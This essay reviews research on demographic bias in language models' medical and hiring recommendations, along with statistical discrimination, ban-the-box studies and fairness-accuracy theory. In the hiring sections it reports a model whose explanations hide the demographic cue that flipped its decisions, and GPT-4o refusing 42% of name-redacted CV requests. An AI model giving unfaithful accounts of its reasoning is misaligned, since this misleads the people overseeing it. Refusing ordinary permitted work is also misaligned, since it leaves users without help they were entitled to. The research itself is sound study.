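In medicine, researchers usually vary the description of the patient. Mahmud Omar and colleagues reported the largest such experiment in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic background. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent the case was,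 which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. According to the abstract of Omar's paper, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. It is less clear how often a patient's background changed a recommendation, since Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional and UCSF says they happened often. Mount Sinai also calls the results a snapshot, and the team has not yet tested the models in hospitals.

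Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up in gastroenterology. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases, each in one version with no stated patient background and 33 versions with different backgrounds. They asked four questions about each version, for a total of 136,000 answers. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. Describing a patient as Black and homeless multiplied the odds of a referral by 1.63, and describing a patient as having a low income multiplied them by 1.49. If the models referred 20% of patients with no stated background, they would refer about 29% and 27% of patients in these two groups. A single language model wrote all the cases, and every model answered the same wording, so the results may partly reflect how that model writes or the wording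 used.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the symptoms and history the same each time and varied only the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, but only slightly. On a five-step scale from monitoring to extraction, GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was on average 0.05 steps more invasive for Hispanic patients, equivalent to one extra step for about one patient in twenty.

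The choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. When the prompt gave neither, the three models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than chance would predict. Saravi and colleagues did not check which recommendations were correct, so they describe their result as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than bias.

### Which differences could a doctor defend?

A patient's background can justify a different recommendation if it changes the probability of disease, or the benefit of treatment, enough to cross a decision threshold. The size of a gap in recommendations does not show whether the gap is justified. Suppose a mental health assessment is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 10% chance of needing one, and the chance is 11% in one group and 9% in everyone else. A doctor who knows nothing else should assess everyone in the group and no one outside it, so a difference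 of two percentage points in need would justify a difference of 100 points in recommendations. But the gain from using the group label would be tiny, and asking each patient a few questions about their mood would probably help more.

Some of the differences in Omar's experiment are easier to defend than others. Homelessness can justify more urgent care, because someone with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed when a patient with the same infection could safely go home. It is much harder to see how homelessness could justify a more invasive procedure. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, which is some reason for extra mental health assessments, but not for every patient regardless of symptoms.

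The difference by income seems to be in the wrong direction. Poorer people have higher rates of many serious diseases, so a low income should, if anything, make a scan more useful. A doctor who worries that the patient can't afford the scan has a reason to discuss the cost, but not to judge the scan unnecessary. Large differences by race are also hard to defend, because Coots and colleagues found that removing race from three American risk formulas changed at most 5% of recommendations.

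Sex is the clearest example of a detail that can matter. Severe abdominal pain in a young woman may be a complication of pregnancy, which calls for tests that a man doesn't need. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of real emergency cases, varying the patient's sex and race. They found that models rated urgency differently for men and women, and that the gap was wider in some racial groups. They counted every such change as bias because the American triage guidelines contain no rules based on demographics, though they acknowledged that sex may justify different decisions. Their results therefore show that the models treated men and women differently without a basis in the guidelines, but not that each difference was a medical mistake.

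Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing their cases carefully. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese language models, uses 19 cases in which the patient's background has little or no connection with complaints such as headache or a sore throat. Researchers can also compare the models with doctors. UCSF reports that the differences Omar and colleagues found did not match what doctors would recommend. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) adds in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that clinical guidelines did not support these differences. This is good evidence against the models' recommendations overall, even if a doctor could defend some of them individually.

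### How irrelevant text can weaken a right answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside models for the cause of such errors. Their main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which a model should complete with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowers the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" relative to any answer whose score is unchanged to about a third of what they were. A longer sentence about computers lowers the score by 2.3, which cuts those odds to about a tenth.

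In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, including the position where the model predicts the next word. The researchers found that the irrelevant sentence leaves the model's information about Germany intact. But the model also builds up information about computers, and some heads carry that information to the position where the model predicts its answer.

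To find the heads most closely linked to the damage, they gave each head h a score:

s(h) = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × loss of support for the right answer]

The loss is the amount by which the head's direct contribution to "Berlin" falls when the irrelevant text is present, or zero if it doesn't fall. Kukreja and colleagues call the heads with high scores "intrusion heads". Without the extra sentence about computers, these heads attend mostly to the question. When the sentence is added, they shift part of their attention to it and add support for related words. Most of their lost support for "Berlin" comes from passing on less from the question, not from the irrelevant words directly reducing it.

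The researchers then blocked about ten such heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four other tasks, so these heads cause a substantial part of the problem but not all of it. The models kept most of the benefit of useful text, because largely different heads retrieve relevant evidence.

It is uncertain how much this mechanism explains about moral and medical choices. Kukreja and colleagues traced it in models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, using factual questions and sentences in which the model had to keep track of names. Intrusion could help explain why even neutral stories disrupted the small Llama model, but it doesn't explain why unpleasant stories did more damage, or why a patient's income changed the choice of tests. Shaw and colleagues suggest that unpleasant stories have this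 effect because people may often write about bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, and a model trained to continue such text learns the excuse too. Similarly, a model trained on text in which rich patients get more scans may reproduce that pattern. Switching off intrusion heads would not necessarily correct either effect.

### Models that ignored irrelevant text

Some models ignore irrelevant material. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, which decide whether a user's request is safe. In one test, 194 requests contained slang or events too recent for most of the models to know. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average accuracy score by about 10%. Giving them the explanation for a different request did not notably lower the score.

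The irrelevant text in this experiment was a short definition with none of the emotional content of Shaw's stories, so it may have been easier to ignore. The same judges were also bad at using information that should have changed their answers. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept using the one they had learned in training. A judge that ignored everything except the request would pass any test that only added irrelevant text, so a fair test of an agent also has to include details that should change its choice.

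### Newer models and agents with cameras

The small models' results show that these errors are possible but are a poor guide to how large the errors are in current models. Shaw and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families and found no consistent trend. In some families, the larger model was more sensitive. In Zheng's experiment, the three newest commercial models shifted more on average than any of the five open-weight ones. But Zheng and colleagues tested those three only on the choices without a right answer, so we don't know whether packaging reviews would also make GPT-5.6 Sol buy the wrong product. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then.

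The type of decision may matter as much as the model. GPT-4.1's choices hardly changed when one action was plainly right, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 40 to 50 points on close calls. Mistakes on close calls reduce expected utility only slightly, but they can still be seriously unfair. A model that decides every near-tie against homeless patients would perform almost as well on average, but it would repeatedly disadvantage those patients.

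Agents receive information from software tools as well as from users' messages. Zheng and colleagues repeated their test with the accounts of failure and success presented as tool results. Four of the five open-weight models still became more cautious after failures and less cautious after successes. Marking the accounts as outside material therefore did not reliably stop them from affecting the decision.

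The image experiments are only a rough guide to how agents with cameras would behave. Shaw's pictures were separate still photographs, which a model could in principle ignore entirely. Saravi and colleagues put the patient's race and sex in the text and left the X-ray unchanged. A vehicle's camera records the colour of a pedestrian's clothes in the same pixels that show there is a pedestrian, so the vehicle can't discard the image to avoid the irrelevant colour without also losing the pedestrian.

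## When does withholding information make discrimination worse?

Removing a criminal record from a job application is much easier than removing the colour of a coat from a camera image. An employer who can't see the record may still care whether the applicant has one, and may guess from the average for the applicant's race. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described this kind of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s.

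### A record that disappears

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 100 of those in group A and 400 of those in group B have a criminal record. In both groups, people without a record have a 70% chance of lasting a year in the job, and people with one have a 40% chance. The employer thinks an interview is worthwhile if an applicant's chance of lasting a year is above 60%.

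An employer who sees the records invites the 900 people from group A and the 600 from group B who have no record. Knowing each person's group does not help this employer, because people with the same record have the same prospects in both groups.

If a law hides the record, the employer's best estimate is the group average, which is 67% for group A and 58% for group B. The employer now invites all of group A and nobody from group B. The 600 people in group B without records lose their interviews, and the 100 people in group A with records gain interviews. The 400 people in group B with records still don't get interviews.

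If the employer couldn't see group membership either, it would estimate everyone's chance of lasting at 62.5% and interview them all. Hiding only the record backfires because it makes group membership useful. If the gain from inviting an applicant is their chance of lasting minus 0.6, hiding the record raises the value of knowing the group from 0 to 0.01 per applicant.

The result also depends on the employer's threshold:

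| Threshold for an interview | Invited if record visible (A, B) | Invited if record hidden (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900, 600 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| 60% | 900, 600 | 1,000, 0 |
| 68% | 900, 600 | 0, 0 |

An employer with a low threshold responds as the law's supporters hope. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether hiding records helps the group that has more of them.

### Ban the box

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, where the question often comes with a box to tick. Employers can still check later, for example after a first interview in New Jersey or a conditional offer in New York City. Supporters expected the laws to help black men in particular, since they are more likely to have convictions.

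Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending 15,220 applications from fictitious men of about 21 or 22 to restaurants, shops and other chain businesses, some before and some after ban-the-box laws took effect in New Jersey and New York City in 2015. The applications came in pairs, one with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white one, and a random half of the applicants had a conviction for a minor property or drug felony. Most of the businesses had never asked about convictions, so they served as a comparison group.

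Employers who asked about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without one. The next table shows callback rates at the stores that had to remove the question.

| Applicant | Before, no conviction | Before, conviction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.8% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| Black | 12.7% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

Callbacks rose across the whole sample between the two periods, so part of each increase was unrelated to the law. But the gap between white and black applicants grew from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points at these stores and shrank slightly at unaffected ones, so the law widened it by an estimated 3.7 points. In the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), white applicants' advantage rises from 7% more callbacks to 43% more. Compared with applicants to unaffected stores, black men without convictions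 lost callbacks and white men with convictions gained them, as in the example of groups A and B.

The size of the change is harder to explain. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans. A conviction reduced the callback rate by 5.2 points. If employers had called back each group at the average of its members' earlier rates, the 19-point difference in conviction rates would have widened the gap by only about 1 point. To widen it by 3.7 points, employers would have had to believe that conviction rates differed by about 70 points.

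Agan and Starr conclude that employers probably overestimate the real difference. That is plausible, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it, because a threshold can turn a small difference between averages into a large difference in invitations. Other results support their view. Some applicants had a year's gap in employment or a high-school equivalency certificate, either of which might suggest time in prison. An employer carefully estimating the chance of a conviction would probably have given these more weight once the question was removed, but neither had a statistically significant effect.

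The experiment measured callbacks rather than jobs, and its main estimate is only just significant, with p-values of about 0.04. Research on employment has produced conflicting results. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen reported in 2020 that the laws led to statistical discrimination against minority men. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the unintended consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study coded the laws. After the corrections, data from the Current Population Survey still gave similar estimates, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a significant effect, although it should have been better able to detect one. Burton and Wasser found no convincing explanation for the difference.

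The type of employer may matter. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes the economist Terry-Ann Craigie's research on public employers. She found more jobs for people with criminal records and no sign of racial stereotyping, but told CCRC that the evidence is mixed once private employers are included. HR Dive mentions 2016 research in which women's job opportunities fell after ban-the-box laws. Statistical discrimination doesn't explain that result, because women are less likely than men to have convictions.

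The experiment is good evidence that private employers treated black applicants worse at the first stage, but it is still unclear whether fewer black men found work as a result.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Even if hiding an input makes decisions less accurate, a policymaker might accept that for the sake of fairness. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out when this makes sense. They define a group's error as the average loss from decisions about its members, which in the simplest case is the share of decisions that are wrong. An algorithm is more accurate if it lowers both groups' errors, and fairer if it narrows the gap between them. One pair of errors (e_A, e_B) dominates another pair (e′_A, e′_B) if

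e_A ≤ e′_A, e_B ≤ e′_B and |e_A − e_B| ≤ |e′_A − e′_B|

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

Policymakers with very different goals can still agree that a dominating pair is better. A utilitarian minimises the average error over everyone, a Rawlsian minimises the error of whichever group does worse, and an egalitarian minimises the gap between the groups' errors and uses accuracy to break ties. Liang and colleagues call anyone with such preferences a designer.

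The shape of the frontier depends on what the inputs reveal about each group. Imagine finding the algorithm that is best for group A, and then the one that is best for group B. The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both algorithms. They are strictly group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. (Inputs also count as group-balanced, though not strictly, if the two groups' errors are equal under both algorithms.)

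If the inputs are group-balanced, no designer has a reason to raise both groups' errors, because the only trade-off is between accuracy for one group and accuracy for the other. If the inputs are group-skewed, someone who cares enough about the gap between the groups' error rates may accept higher errors for both to narrow it. Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of payoffs over one that was better for everyone.

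### When hiding group membership hurts every designer

Suppose a blood test gives a low, middle or high reading. Patients with low readings are always healthy, and patients with high readings are always ill. In each of two groups, A and B, 30% of patients get a middle reading. Of these patients, 80% are ill in group A but only 20% in group B. An algorithm that can't see group membership has to follow the same rule for everyone with a middle reading.

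| Rule for middle readings | Group A's error | Group B's error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 6% | 24% |
| Treat no one | 24% | 6% |
| Treat a random half | 15% | 15% |
| Treat only group A | 6% | 6% |

These inputs are strictly group-balanced, because treating everyone is best for group A, treating no one is best for group B, and each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule. Without group membership, the two groups' errors add up to at least 30%. With it, the algorithm can achieve a 6% error for each group, which dominates every other rule in the table. A utilitarian, a Rawlsian and an egalitarian would all prefer this result.

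This holds for any strictly group-balanced inputs. If an algorithm can treat the groups differently, it can give each group its lowest possible error at the same time. If one group still does better, a designer who dislikes the gap can narrow it by making decisions worse for that group alone.

For group-skewed inputs, the argument fails for at least one designer. If the algorithm is already the best one for the group with the higher error, adding group membership can't reduce that group's error any further. It can only reduce the other group's error, which widens the gap, so a designer who liked the original result needn't see the change as an improvement. Excluding group membership therefore hurts *every* designer if and only if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced.

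Liang and colleagues examined two hospital datasets, and neither was strictly group-balanced. The first covers 48,784 patients, and the task was to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. White patients had a lower error than Black patients under both the algorithm best for White patients (1.8% against 4.9%) and the one best for Black patients (1.9% against 4.2%), so the inputs are group-skewed. The second has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital. Men and women both had errors of about 39% whichever group the algorithm favoured.

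In both datasets, using a separate algorithm for each group made little difference to a utilitarian designer or to one who cared only about the gap. Designers who valued both accuracy and fairness gained more. The theorem gives an exact condition for when a ban hurts everyone, but two datasets can't show how often real data meet it.

### Regulators who control only the inputs

The hospital, bank or employer using an algorithm usually writes it, and may care only about accuracy. A regulator can still influence the result by garbling the inputs, which includes removing them, coarsening them or adding noise. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the law school's admissions committee only the range in which each applicant's entrance test score fell.

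In principle, a regulator could garble a patient's data by replacing all of it with a single recommendation to treat or not to treat. A hospital that cares about accuracy would follow these recommendations as long as they produced a lower overall error than making the same decision for everyone. The regulator can therefore bring about any achievable pair of errors that the hospital prefers to having no information. That includes every point on the frontier in the diabetes data, but it excludes the fairest point in the chronic illness data, where so few patients are seriously ill that a hospital gets a lower overall error by classifying everyone as low-risk.

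An example from Liang and colleagues shows why a regulator might want to ban a test completely. Half of each group is ill, and the test is always right for group A but right only 60% of the time for group B. Without the test, the hospital gets half of its decisions wrong in both groups. With it, the error rate is 0% for group A and 40% for group B. An egalitarian regulator who cares most about equal error rates would ban the test, even though both groups would then do worse. Adding the same noise to everyone's results wouldn't equalize the errors, since whatever information remained would still be more accurate for group A.

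If the regulator can use group membership, it can do better by reversing 40% of group A's results before the hospital sees them and leaving group B's alone. Both groups then have an error of 40%, lower than the 50% under the ban. The hospital's algorithm doesn't need group membership as an input, although the procedure as a whole treats the groups differently. Patients in group A could fairly object that the regulator is corrupting accurate test results without helping group B, whose error would have been 40% anyway.

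Whether a designer should add such noise depends on the relative weight of accuracy and fairness. Suppose the designer wants to minimise

γ_A e_A + γ_B e_B + γ_F |e_A − e_B|

where the γs are weights and group A has the lower error. Raising group A's error by one point costs γ_A and, by narrowing the gap, gains γ_F. Adding noise to group A's data is therefore worthwhile only if γ_F is greater than γ_A. Otherwise the regulator should release everything.

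More generally, if a regulator can use group membership, banning any other decision-relevant input hurts every designer. An input is decision-relevant if, in each group, it would change the best decision for some people whose other data are the same. Such an input reduces the lowest possible error for both groups, and a designer worried about the gap in error between them can add noise to the data of the group that gains too much. The abstract of *Algorithm Design*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), states the results on banning group identity and other informative inputs for the case where inputs are not group-skewed.

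In university admissions, test scores predict college success in every group, but better in some than in others. Liang and colleagues argue that a designer who could use race would always do better to keep the scores in some form. But the US Supreme Court has ruled against affirmative action in admissions, and a designer who cannot use race may have a reason to exclude the scores if they care enough about fairness.

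These results assume that the regulator can garble data in any way, including differently for each group, which many laws would probably forbid. They therefore don't mean that a regulator should always prefer releasing an input to banning it. If a regulator can only allow or ban the medical test in the example, allowing it leads to errors of 0% and 40%, whether or not the hospital knows each patient's group, so an egalitarian would still choose the ban.

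### Simple models and incomplete records

Engineers can also unintentionally withhold information by keeping a model simple. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that simplifying a model creates a reason to use group membership, even if membership was irrelevant before.

Suppose a college has 100 places and knows the high school grades of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Applicants who took hard courses have a 90% chance of graduating, and those who took easy ones have a 70% chance, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 75 took hard courses, compared with 25 in group B. Group membership doesn't improve the predictions of a model that uses both grades and courses. But the average chance of graduating is 85% in group A and 75% in group B, so if the college simplifies the model to use only grades, group membership helps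 predict who will graduate.

| What the college uses to choose | Average chance of graduating | Places for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only, with a lottery | 80% | 50 |
| Grades and group | 85% | 0 |
| Grades and courses | 90% | 25 |
| Grades, plus hard courses for group B only | 81% | 57 |

The second row has the same cause as the discrimination against group B when the employer couldn't see criminal records. A group B student who took hard courses has the same prospects as a group A student who took them, but loses any chance of a place. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, in a broad class of models, simplification creates an incentive to discriminate whenever one group has less favourable characteristics on average.

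They also prove that for any simple rule, some more complex rule does better on both efficiency (the average quality of the people admitted) and equity (the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group). In the last row, for example, the college first admits the 25 members of group B who took hard courses, then holds a lottery for the remaining places. Compared with the grades-only lottery, more students graduate and more places go to group B. But the rule gives credit for hard courses only to group B, which many people would consider unfair and which may be illegal. The rule in the third row avoids that objection, but it gives group B half as many places as the simple lottery does.

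Poor records can make group membership useful for a similar reason. A family history of cancer is an important predictor of a patient's own risk, but American medical records of it are less reliable for Black patients. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson studied about 78,000 adults in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (2024). They found that a reported family history predicted colorectal cancer better for White participants than for Black ones. A formula without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, who might then get earlier screening.

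Including race in a risk formula can correct for missing data. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups have a relative with cancer. Those people have a 6% risk of cancer themselves, and everyone else has a 3% risk. Doctors record every affected relative in group A but only half of them in group B. Someone in group A with no recorded family history has a 3% risk. Someone in group B with no recorded family history has a risk of about 3.16%, because about one in nineteen of them has an affected relative who wasn't recorded. A formula that doesn't include group membership estimates the risk at about 3.08% for both people.

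In this example the correction is small and would change few decisions, which is consistent with the small benefit of using race that Coots and colleagues measured for other diseases. It is also a poor substitute for better records, because it raises the estimate for everyone in group B with no family history on file, whereas asking about relatives would identify the few who are at higher risk.

### Beliefs, motives and measures of fairness

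The theorems in *Algorithm Design* assume that everyone knows the true probabilities. In practice, a regulator has only a sample. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides statistical tests that use a sample to assess whether excluding an input is optimal. Such tests can't correct an employer's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the employer in the first example has a threshold of 55% but wrongly believes that 60% of group B have a criminal record. With the record hidden, the employer estimates group B's average chance at 52%, instead of 58%, and rejects everyone in the group. An employer with accurate beliefs and the same threshold would invite everyone.

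The theorems also assume that whoever chooses the algorithm wants to reduce both groups' errors, does so perfectly, and has preferences that the regulator knows. An employer who dislikes one group doesn't fit this description, although Liang and colleagues show that revealing group membership can still be optimal if the bias is mild. An AI model that recommends different care because of an irrelevant detail doesn't fit it either, and hiding group membership from such a model could improve its decisions.

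The assumption that fairness means similar errors is easier to dispute. With the employer's original threshold of 60%, wrongly inviting someone costs 0.6 and wrongly rejecting someone costs 0.4. These costs determine each group's average loss:

| What the employer sees | Share invited (A, B) | Average loss (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Record and group | 90%, 60% | 0.178, 0.172 |
| Group only | 100%, 0% | 0.198, 0.232 |
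| Neither | 100%, 100% | 0.198, 0.252 |

Judged by these losses, hiding both the record and the group is the worst policy, because it gives group B its highest loss and creates the widest gap between the groups. Yet it is the only policy that gives both groups the same chance of an interview. It also gives everyone with a record a chance of an interview, which was the purpose of ban-the-box laws. Liang and colleagues extend part of their theory to allow for this kind of disagreement. In the extension, a designer can judge accuracy by whether the employer hires suitable people, and fairness by how often it hires from each group.

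## How can an agent's inputs be restricted, and does it work?

An employer can hide applicants' criminal records from its hiring staff by removing one question from the application form. Hiding an applicant's sex from a language model is harder, because a name, a photograph or a list of hobbies may reveal it. Engineers have six main methods for restricting an agent's inputs.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
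|---|---|---|
| Not sensing | a sensor that captures only what matters | nobody can recover the data later, even to check for bias |
| Deleting or redacting | software that finds every mention | other details reveal the same fact |
| Coarsening | knowledge of which differences matter | the decision threshold moves, or near-identical people fall into different bands |
| Telling the model to ignore a feature | control of the prompt | the model responds to the feature anyway |
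| Editing the model's internal representation | access to the model's internals | other decisions change too |
| Revealing facts in stages | time, and a record of each stage | the agent misresponds at the last stage |

### Not sensing, and coarsening

The vehicle at the crossing could rely on radar, which doesn't record the colour of anyone's clothes. A shape's darkness then couldn't cause it to drive on, but it also couldn't detect a traffic light. Converting a camera's images to grey removes colour and keeps the traffic light's position, but a dark coat still looks dark. Engineers therefore have to know which aspect of the data causes the error. Even radar may preserve a proxy for age, since a child usually returns a weaker echo than an adult.

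Coarsening an input doesn't make decisions worse if it preserves every difference that could change the best action. Suppose a clinic's software uses age only to decide whether to offer a test that starts at 50. A field that records whether the patient is 50 or over supports the same decisions as a date of birth. But if doctors later lower the starting age to 45, the software can't identify the patients aged 45 to 49.

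Age bands would work badly for the rescue drone if, as Savulescu and colleagues suggested, only large differences in remaining years of life should count. With bands of under 40, 40 to 64, and 65 or over, the drone would treat people aged 64 and 65 differently even though it treats people aged 40 and 64 alike. A better method would compare the two ages first and send the drone only the result, which is whether the gap is large and, if so, which person is younger.

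### The same CV under 24 names

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared redacting applicants' names with instructing models to ignore gender. They took 60 real American CVs, half from finance and half from healthcare, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Every applicant had the surname Sato and one of 24 first names, 12 clearly male and 12 clearly female. Five models scored each CV from 1 to 10 under every name, for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. They did this with the name visible, with the name visible and the instruction added, and with the name removed, for a total of 43,200 requests.

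With the name visible and no instruction, female names raised the overall score by an average of 0.162 points, equivalent to one extra point for about one in six women. The models also rated women higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold about 11% of management jobs in Japan.

The instruction told the models to ignore the name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The average gap fell only to 0.137 points. The next table shows each model's gap divided by the standard deviation of the differences between its paired scores, which makes it easier to compare models that score differently. Positive numbers indicate a gap in favour of women.

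| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.125 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.343 without the instruction, and its gap was still statistically significant with it. Llama's gap was significant only with the instruction. Perhaps mentioning gender drew the model's attention to it, though a change this small could also be due to chance.

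Hoffstedde and colleagues' conclusion that the instruction failed to reduce the bias in any of the five models is too strong, because three of the four gaps in the table shrank. They estimate that the instruction changed the gap by −0.023 points (95% confidence interval −0.068 to +0.021), so it may have removed about two-fifths of the gap or none of it. They also tested only one wording of the instruction.

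The redaction filter replaced every name with a placeholder, which removed 0.135 points of an estimated 0.139-point gap. This result was certain in advance, because the male and female versions of a CV were word-for-word identical without the name. It confirms that the name caused the gap in this experiment, but it can't show that redaction would work on ordinary applications. The standard Japanese format includes a photograph, for instance, and Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages led to bias in CVs without names.

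The redaction results leave out GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute this to a clash with the model's content filter. GPT-4o had the largest gap, so redaction was hardest to use where it was most needed. An employer who didn't notice the refusals might drop those applicants, which would harm them far more than losing a sixth of a point. An applicant number might work better than the placeholder, but the study didn't test one.

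### Instructions that stop working

Earlier experiments had found that simple instructions could almost eliminate bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) show that this result depended on unrealistically simple prompts. They gave models real CVs from information technology and asked whether to interview each applicant, using names and pronouns to signal race (black or white) and sex. They tested four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring. When the prompt contained little else, the models chose applicants from all groups for interview at nearly the same rate.

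The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CV. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps were about 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for individual instructions.

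Every gap favoured black applicants over white ones or women over men. Deleting the diversity statements from Meta's description made little difference. Having the commercial models write out their reasoning removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

An employer couldn't have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's demographic details changed, yet race and sex never appeared in its explanations. It recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", citing her 20 years of experience, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose CV was otherwise identical, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

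Some instructions also have side effects. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most recommended paying her less. Adding a sentence about diversity and fairness did not reduce bias consistently, and neither did asking for reasons, though both worked best on pay. This is possibly because the prompts make models more favourable to women in general, which would narrow the pay gap but widen the hiring gap. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

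Redacting names wouldn't have solved the problem that Karvonen and Marks found. When they added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names, models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, over applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. A college can signal prestige as well as race, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race.

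### Editing what the model represents

Better evidence came from changing the models internally. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks used this to neutralise race and sex in four steps:

1. They ran the model on invented cases that signalled different races and averaged the activations for each group, layer by layer.
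2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction, u, for race.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model read a real CV, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the midpoint is 3, and a CV at 3.8 moves back by 0.8 to reach it. The same procedure gives a direction for sex, and the software makes both corrections at every position in the text and in every layer.

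In four open-weight models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction in separate, invented cases. That suggests the models had inferred race from the college.

The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With realistic company details, it also raised the share of applicants that Gemma-3 12B would interview from 53.5% to 67.0%. This rise is too large to come only from correcting bias, although Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect that correction. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would increase the average by about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps were 12 points, the average would rise by about 12 points, less than the actual 13.5. The edit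 must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would need to check how selective an edited model is.

An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't edit the model's activations, though the company that runs it could. The method also removes only information along the directions the researchers found, and they tested it on only two races and two sexes. In medicine, removing information about a patient's sex in every case could be dangerous, because a model assessing severe abdominal pain needs to consider pregnancy.

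### Revealing facts in stages

Forensic scientists have a method for handling facts that matter to one part of a decision but could distort another. A DNA analyst must compare a crime-scene sample with a suspect's profile, but seeing the profile first can influence how the analyst reads an ambiguous sample. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed "sequential unmasking", in which the analyst interprets the sample, writes down the result, and only then sees the suspect's profile. A later version by Itiel Dror and colleagues lets examiners revise their first conclusion if they record the change.

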